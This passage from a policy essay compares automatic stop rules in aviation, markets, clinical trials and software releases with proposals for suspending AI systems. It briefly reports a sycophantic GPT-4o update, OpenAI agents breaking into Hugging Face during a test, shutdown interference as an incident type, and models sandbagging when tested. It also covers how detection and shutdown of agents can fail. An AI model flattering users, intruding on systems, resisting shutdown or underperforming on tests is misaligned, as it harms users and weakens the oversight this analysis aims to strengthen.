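Federal officials have used the same approach with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 similar violations by late November, several of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, and the district had no permit it could suspend. In December the company recalled about 3,000 cars by software update, but the district reported further violations.

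In January 2026 a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened another investigation, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order a halt, began examining the school bus cases. Neither step took the cars off the road. A full suspension would have been hard to justify on this evidence alone, since Waymo's published data show fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have. A ban near schools at certain hours would have been far less disruptive.

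Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the company must redirect them within two minutes. Police can also issue a notice to the company when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. The state DMV's revised rules, first proposed in April 2025, let it restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive, instead of suspending its permit.

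### Restrictions that replace a stop

| Case | From first accident or investigation to action | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2013 | 9 days | Grounded the type |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 135 days | Grounded the type |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | 1 day | Grounded 171 planes |
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days | Suspended driverless operation |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2021–23 | 28 months | Obtained a software update |

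The FAA had the same legal power in all three aircraft cases, so the law alone can't explain why it acted faster in some than in others. It acted fastest when it could see the failure without the manufacturer's data. Boeing and Cruise had information that would have strengthened the case for stopping, and regulators learned it late or from someone else.

A partial restriction can also delay a necessary stop. The 2024 order grounded the suspect planes, and the Cruise order required a human in the driver's seat again. By contrast, the 2018 order to MAX pilots and Tesla's new warnings left the planes and cars in use and relied on people to react in time. The order to pilots was quick and cheap, and it gave the FAA a reason to believe it had already dealt with the danger.

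## Do stops triggered by a measured threshold work?

The FAA's managers spent three days deciding whether the evidence justified grounding the 737 MAX. With a stop tied to a measured threshold, people make most of that decision in advance, when they choose the number. AI companies use the same idea in their capability thresholds, but their managers still have to interpret the tests. Stock exchanges use a much more automatic version, and researchers have studied its effects.

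### Trading halts on American exchanges

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. US exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a steep fall so that investors can gather information instead of selling in a panic. The current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close.

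| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 15 minutes |
| 20% | Rest of the day |

The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m. Nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified, because a computer checks the index every second and sends out the halt message, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, their industry regulator and six financial firms.

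The exchanges halted trading at the 7 per cent threshold four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 9 and 12 March the S&P 500 reached the threshold within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March it took one second. The last halt came shortly before 1 p.m. on 18 March. Each time, trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The index closed between 5 and 12 per cent down on those days and never reached the 13 per cent threshold.

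Part of the system still depended on a conference call. The Chicago exchange CME manually stopped trading in futures (contracts on the index's later value) about a minute after each halt began. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because price swings subsided after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Both groups represent organisations that run the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, another study of the same four days, found that price swings and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened. But investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest,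 and on balance the results support the halts.

No study can observe the same days without a halt. Hui Chen, a finance professor, told MIT Sloan that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared a 7 per cent fall, so the market would probably have coped without one. If Chen is right, the halts did little for investors and delayed those with ordinary reasons to sell.

### The magnet effect

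A threshold that halts trading can also cause the price fall it is meant to interrupt. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so some sell early when they expect one. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market mathematically with and without a halt, and found the magnet effect in the version with a halt. They then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the index approached a threshold, trading increased, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises.

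China had what looked like an extreme case in January 2016. New rules halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent in either direction, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the index reached the 5 per cent threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27 and stopped for the day six minutes later. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and trading lasted about a minute after it resumed. By then Shanghai share prices had fallen 12 per cent since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The regulator suspended the rules that evening.

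Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that a spokesman for the regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Analysts blamed thresholds that were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so they had reason to sell at once. The equivalent gap in the American rules is 13 points, from 7 to 20 per cent, with another short halt in between.

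American exchanges had made a similar mistake. They set their thresholds in points on the Dow, and as the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. A fall of 250 points was 12 per cent in 1988. In October 1997 the exchanges halted trading after a fall of 350 points, which by then was only 4.5 per cent. The market reopened, fell another 200 points and closed for the day. Officials later found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, but these proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes without a halt. The present thresholds date from 2012.

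The evidence on the magnet effect conflicts even for China. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold, but not in a comparison period without the rules. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not change, so a study of those measures alone would have found no magnet effect. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

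The MWCB Working Group rejects the magnet effect at the 7 and 13 per cent thresholds in the United States. It argues that the index kept falling after the halts in March 2020 without reaching 13 per cent, and that it fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7. This is weak evidence, since prices after a halt reveal little about selling just before it, and 11 March is only one day on which the index came close to a threshold. The trade body's study examined the minutes before the halts and found that traders held back from aggressive selling. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. Chen and colleagues used years of data, but the index fell by 6 per cent or more on only five days in that period, so their evidence close to the threshold is also limited.

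Trading halts are becoming routine in South Korea. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8 per cent down for over a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026 it halted trading three minutes after the opening, following a fall in American technology shares. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that this was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. American exchanges used theirs five times between 1988 and 2020.

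Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends computer-generated orders for five minutes when futures move sharply. By late July the exchange had used it 43 times on the KOSPI in 2026, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that critics think investors rush to place orders before a suspension and that other orders pile up during it. On 28 and 29 July the sidecar failed to prevent a full halt. An economist told Lee that overheated prices had to fall anyway. The number of halts does not show whether the critics are right, because a very volatile market would cross the threshold often even if nobody rushed to sell.

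Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, and checking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Prices may fall steeply because the market is broken or because it has correctly absorbed terrible news, and a price threshold doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Stopping a clinical trial early

Medical researchers face a related problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. If a new drug is clearly harmful or clearly better, continuing the trial hurts some of the participants. But every extra check makes it more likely that a convincing result will appear by chance.

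Researchers conventionally accept a result as significant at the 5 per cent level, which means that a useless drug would produce a difference that large in only 5 per cent of trials. Suppose they check five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as a result reaches that level. If the five checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

The real figure is about 14 per cent, because each check includes the data from the earlier ones. That is still almost three times the intended rate.

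In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping boundary that starts very strict and becomes easier to cross as data accumulate. Let Z be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. With five planned checks, the researchers stop at check *k* if the size of Z exceeds

2.04 × √(5/*k*).

Z has to exceed 4.56 at the first check and 2.04 at the last. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires 1.96. The next table converts these values into significance levels.

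| Check | Chance of a false alarm so far, testing at 5% each time | Level required by O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary keeps the total chance of a false alarm over all five checks at 5 per cent. The trial needs only a few more participants, at most about 3 per cent, to be as likely to detect a real effect. But an early check will catch only a very large effect, so researchers often set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit.

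An independent board usually compares the results with the stopping boundary and recommends whether to stop the trial. Because crossing the boundary does not usually stop the trial automatically, the board can also consider side effects or errors in the data.

JUPITER, a trial of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, used boundaries of this type. It enrolled 17,802 people who had no history of heart disease or high cholesterol at the time, but had signs of inflammation in their blood. The researchers had planned to continue until 520 participants had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a related event. They stopped in March 2008 on the board's advice, after a median follow-up of 1.9 years. By then there had been 142 events in the group taking the drug and 251 in the equally large placebo group, a reduction of about 44 per cent.

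Critics objected that trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate that benefit, because lucky results are more likely to cross the stopping boundary. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same questions that had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment showed a 20 per cent reduction in risk in the completed trials, it would typically have shown a 43 per cent reduction in the stopped ones (a relative risk of 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57).

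Some statisticians replied that this comparison overstates the bias. The luckier trials stopped early, which left the less lucky ones in the comparison group, so the true effect probably lies between the two groups' results. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn calculated in 2009 that the exaggeration is small once a trial has collected at least half of its planned data. JUPITER had recorded about three-quarters of its planned events when it stopped, so luck probably explains little of its result. The shorter follow-up is a more serious limitation. Doctors reported new diabetes in 270 people taking the drug and 216 taking the placebo, and a longer trial would have given a better estimate of that risk.

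### Releasing software in stages

Software companies often run a similar experiment on their own users. They give a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of them and compare this group's crash rate, or another measure, with that of users on the old version. If the difference crosses a threshold, a program automatically restores the old version, a step engineers call a rollback. Otherwise the company extends the new version to 10 per cent of users, then half, then everyone.

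In an invented example, the old version crashes in 100 of every 100,000 sessions and the new one in 150. The company compares 100,000 sessions of each and restores the old version if the new one has more than 40 extra crashes. A single check would catch the fault about three times in four and would wrongly reject a harmless version about once in 400. If the check is repeated every few minutes, false alarms accumulate as they do in a trial, so the company needs a stricter threshold. The check would also almost certainly miss a fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000, because there would be only about one extra case.

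At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to all customers' Windows machines that were online, all at once rather than in stages. Its software protects computers from attack and runs deep inside Windows. The rules used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. A checking program had wrongly passed the file.

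CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could not start properly, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike needed about six days to get 97 per cent of its Windows installations back online. If it had sent the file to a random 1 per cent of machines first and waited for their status data, about 85,000 would have crashed.

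CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent detection rules to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. The reason was sound, since a delay of several days could leave customers exposed. But a first stage of even an hour would have revealed this fault, and the company later began releasing detection rules in stages too.

Releasing an update in stages did not protect users of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong things. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively, including when they described delusions or wanted to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

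The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. Part of the problem was that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. An automatic rollback triggered by low user approval would have left the update in place, because excessive agreement raised approval. People noticed the problem by reading the answers. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the metrics were good.

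### Stops that people have to choose

In aviation, crossing a threshold often requires a person to act instead of triggering an automatic stop. Airlines set limits for an aircraft's speed, path and rate of descent as it nears the runway. If the aircraft is outside those limits at a set height, the approach is unstable, and the pilots must abandon the landing, climb away and try again. They do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches and continue in the rest, according to figures Perez takes from a 2017 project by the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety body.

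Most of these landings end safely, so pilots learn from experience that the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Abandoning a landing close to the ground also carries risks. The foundation recommended better training and limits that pilots would find more realistic. The present rule gives little protection because pilots ignore it 97 per cent of the time, though perfect compliance might not be safest either. Perez notes that the industry has also added automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

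People can fail to stop a machine even when the danger is obvious. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but publicity is cheap. However, it may encourage pranks, and a sudden stop can injure riders. For that reason, Washington's transit authority did not advertise its buttons until after an escalator there strangled a rider.

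### Alarms that workers misread

A threshold is also useless if people misunderstand the measurement. On 15 November 2014 a toxic gas, methyl mercaptan, killed four workers at a DuPont pesticide plant in La Porte, Texas. Workers had spent days trying to unblock a pipe. When they warmed it with hot water, the blockage cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed through open valves into pipes meant for waste gas.

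The pressure in those pipes rose and set off alarms in the control room. Liquid often collected in the pipes and caused similar alarms, so the operators assumed this was the usual problem and did not connect the alarms with their work on the blocked pipe. Two workers went to drain the liquid, as they had done before, and released the gas inside the building. Some of the people who died had come to help. Nearly 24,000 pounds of gas escaped, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident.

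The alarms had correctly detected high pressure. A lower threshold would have warned the operators earlier, but they would probably have misread that warning too, because they were used to frequent harmless alarms. A gas sensor that closed the supply valves automatically would have worked without the operators having to interpret it. But it would also have shut the plant down after every harmless leak large enough to trigger it, which would have given managers a reason to raise the threshold or switch the sensor off.

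Attackers can also interfere with an automatic shutdown. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

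## What would an automatic suspension rule for AI need?

The US government already has an automatic suspension rule for its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget issued it on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Agencies had 365 days to document minimum safeguards for each "high-impact" use of AI. They must "safely discontinue" any such use that lacks the safeguards, without waiting for a complaint or a ruling.

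A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to the budget office within 30 days and must recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but the agency must still, where feasible, apply the safeguards and let people choose whether to take part. The rule does not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

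### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies omitted some of the safeguard information required by the memorandum for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed, though a blank field does not prove that the safeguard itself was missing.

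The deadline did prompt some work. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, based on inquiries to 28 agencies, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. But the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system still did not meet all the requirements, and five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

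Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department's immigration enforcement agency had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the information about its safeguards. The department also retired a tool that had scored how likely immigrants were to abscond since 2019. It is unclear whether the deadline caused that decision.

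Agencies barely used the waiver, and FedScoop's one example covered a document search tool that was not high-impact anyway. Agencies probably found it easier to decide that a use was not high-impact, because that decision exempts the use from every safeguard and does not have to be renewed each year. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools this way, which may well have been correct. Across the government, agencies had decided that 110 uses were not high-impact even though they fell into categories that normally count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

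In August 2026 the government's personnel office widened this exit. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains that the office advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. That is reasonable if the official studies every application, but an official who reads only the AI's shortlist never reviews the people it left out.

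The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April. In September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general thought a model that flags possible fraud in pandemic loans should count as high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed. The agency has since agreed to create a process, but it will still decide which of its uses the rule covers, and the memorandum gives the public no right to challenge those decisions.

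### The choices a rule has to make

M-25-21 set a clear date but left its coverage unclear. A rule for AI companies needs a trigger, such as a confirmed break-in by an AI agent, that someone outside the company can check using records the agent cannot alter. The rule must also specify who may invoke the trigger. More people should be able to raise an alarm than to halt a service, since rivals could otherwise file complaints just to cause delay. Perez would give a larger role to the businesses that use a system, because they see how it performs. Credible evidence from them would oblige the regulator to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a set date.

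A narrow scope and a short time limit reduce the damage from a mistaken suspension. The order against Fable 5 had no end date and in effect cut off every user. A rule could instead suspend one function, such as an agent's access to outside networks, for a few days. A short limit, as with the 100-day stay on government contracts, makes it more reasonable to halt something before anyone has proved a fault.

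An override lets an essential service continue. The company should have to show that stopping the service would do more harm than continuing it, and someone outside the company should decide within hours. If the regulator wants to extend the suspension, the burden of proof should shift to it, because by then it has had time to examine the evidence.

Stopping an AI agent safely is harder than switching off a chatbot. Perez lists six places to halt one: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the electricity supply. Different firms often control these. If the provider stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and cutting the power can destroy records that investigators need. Perez would therefore require a shutdown plan, binding on every firm involved, before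 the agent is deployed. Stop commands also need authentication, or an attacker could use one to shut down a hospital's system.

The suspension order should state the conditions for a restart and who certifies that they have been met, which the Fable order did not. Someone also has to pay for wrongful stops. A claimant who wins an injunction posts a bond for this purpose, but an automatic stop may have no claimant. A regulator that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate to stop a dangerous system, so a fund financed by AI developers is probably better.

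The rule also has to close the loopholes that agencies used in 2026. A company could relabel a product as a pilot, describe an incident as a test, or release the same model under a new name. One solution is to keep applying the rule to a disputed system until an outside reviewer agrees that it is exempt.

### How current proposals compare

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. Serious incidents include unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a "loss-of-control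 scenario". Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill would require companies to build in the ability to stop a model, preserve its weights and records after an order, and submit to an audit of their compliance. The emergency power would apply only after an incident, which a company would have up to 15 days to report. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit, which took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion from defence work. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

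The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is too wide. It includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The bill is also arguably too narrow, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply, although the government could have answered that the agents had left the controlled environment by then.

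An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Developers would also have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to Perez, no American proposal before the AI Kill Switch Act would have given a public authority power over a system already in operation.

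Perez would go further and let regulators order cloud companies and other intermediaries to interrupt an agent when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would state the reasons for it and the conditions for restarting the agent, and would expire after a short period unless the regulator showed that it was still necessary. The proposal would fill the main gaps in the bill. But an official would still have to decide each case, and Perez does not specify how short the period should be.

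| Choice | M-25-21 | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safeguards missing after a date | Serious incident | Serious, imminent harm |
| Who can invoke it | The agency itself | Secretary of Homeland Security | The supervising agency |
| Scope | The AI function | From one account to full shutdown | Specified activity |
| Time limit | Until compliant | None | Short, renewable |
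| Override or review | Waiver by the agency's AI officer | Petition that does not pause the order | Prompt review |
| Safe shutdown | Required | Save weights and records, tell users | Joint plan before deployment |
| Restart condition | Safeguards in place | None | Stated in the order |
| Compensation | None | None | None proposed |
| Likely way round it | Relabelling, pilots | Testing, internal use | Firms in other countries |

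Other proposals would tighten control before an incident. Banks must hold more capital when they take more risk, and Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would have laboratories strengthen the safeguards on models they use internally in a similar way. One measure is

risk = training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach lie between 0 and 1. If a laboratory connects a model to more systems and its reach rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the score rises fivefold, and the laboratory might have to isolate the model from networks or deploy it more slowly. A second measure counts hours of expert testing but discounts testers who lack independence or access. Using Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200. A third tracks whether the model still behaves safely under pressure.

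Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry, so an unchanged model's score falls as others advance, even though the model is no safer. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies that would run the system can require laboratories to report.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for less, starting with steps a company could take next week. The company would publish how long it took to build and check each model, name the people who can stop one, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. They call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". Publishing this information wouldn't stop a model, so they would later add a contract that lets an outsider order a stop, and then a law. A law could use the published times as a trigger, such as by blocking a new model until outsiders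 had finished checking the last one. But a company could then release its next model sooner by arranging a superficial check.

A limit on the computing power used for training would apply before a dangerous model exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose preventing training runs above a set amount of computation, using chips with built-in caps, licences and a register of chips. They prefer measuring computation to testing capabilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. But developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, then in three years a cap set today would allow a model that would take eight times the cap to train now. Experts would have to keep lowering the cap. Some of the chip controls are not ready, and the plan depends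 on international cooperation.

### Objections to automatic suspension

A government could use a suspension power to punish a company it dislikes. A federal court found that the Trump administration had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A narrow trigger, published reasons and a fixed end date would make such abuse harder than it is under the export-control law that officials used against Fable 5. These limits would help only if the new rule replaced such improvised powers, because officials who kept both could choose whichever suited them.

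Sudden suspensions also hurt people who depend on a service. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. Keeping a backup ready for this costs money every year, even if no suspension happens. A partial halt reduces the need for a backup, as does keeping an older model available, as Anthropic did in June.

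Some critics would worry that foreign rivals gain ground while an American company is suspended, but a few days is a small part of a lead measured in months, and the rule can also bind foreign companies that sell in the same market. The objection is much stronger against a long cap on training, though even then rivals can sometimes check on each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Cold War superpowers, which opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987.

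Tests are a weak basis for triggering a suspension because models can deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being tested, as research cited by Mehta shows. A rule can rely on incidents instead, but then no suspension can happen until after the first incident. The rule can also treat a missing test as a failed one, much as M-25-21 treats missing safeguards.

### An invented 72-hour suspension

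The figures in this example are invented. A company releases a hosted model to 5 per cent of its 200,000 business customers, then to 25 per cent, then to everyone. At the second stage, 50,000 customers have the model, and 20,000 of them use it to run agents. The law defines an incident as an agent's unauthorised entry into an outside computer system, confirmed from logs that the agent cannot alter. A confirmed incident suspends all agent functions for 72 hours, but the model continues to answer questions.

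| Step | Time taken | Hours since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 hours | 6 |
| Order | 3 hours | 9 |
| Compliance | 3 hours | 12 |
| First suspension ends | 72 hours | 84 |
| Extension ends, if used | 72 hours | 156 |

Monitoring software raises the alarm after six hours. The regulator's duty officer compares the logs with the definition and sends the order within another three hours, without judging who was at fault. The company blocks new agent tasks immediately and safely shuts down the running ones over the next three hours. The time to remedy is 12 hours, compared with about 11 days for the fastest of the six court rulings on AI injunctions.

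The halt comes too late to prevent the break-in. Perez suggests a delay before some actions become final. If banks waited 24 hours before completing large payments ordered by agents, the company could still cancel any that this agent had ordered.

The regulator can extend the suspension once, but only if it publishes its findings and restart conditions before hour 84. Otherwise the suspension lapses. The company can end an extension early by having an independent tester repeat the experiment and show that the repair blocks the same attack. The model then returns to 5 per cent of customers first. After hour 156, the regulator needs a court order to continue the suspension.

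Suppose the alarm was false. Each of the 20,000 customers loses $60 a day by switching to an older model or doing the work by hand, and the company loses $400,000 a day in profit. The cost of 72 hours is

3 × (20,000 × $60 + $400,000) = $4.8 million.

An extension would double this. If the false alarm came after full release and the losses grew in proportion, 72 hours would cost $19.2 million, which is a good reason to release in stages.

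The suspension costs as much when the alarm is genuine as when it is false. If only one alarm in five is genuine, each justified suspension has to prevent more than $24 million of harm for the rule to be worthwhile. A serious intrusion could easily do that much damage, but most minor ones would not, so the definition should exclude them.

### Where the invented rule fails

If the company published the model's weights, releasing in stages would no longer work, because the first download would give someone a complete copy. Detection would take longer, because the company would have to wait for victims to report an attack. The regulator could still send its order within three hours, but the company could not comply. Cloud companies could stop any copies they identified on their servers, but copies on private machines would keep running, and their users would not have to meet a restart condition.

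The rule can still help before the weights are published. If the company had to offer the model as a hosted service for a month first, an incident during that month could postpone the release.

Compliance is much easier with internal deployment because the developer controls every copy. Detection is the weak step because there are no outside customers to complain. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had done. If detection took 60 days instead of six hours, the halt would come on day 61. The company might also classify the incident as part of a test. Independent evaluators with access to the logs could report it sooner, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that such evaluators can only look and warn.

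By day 61 the model might have spent two months writing code and training data for its successor. The suspension would have to cover that material too, and the company could comply only if it had kept a record of what the model produced.
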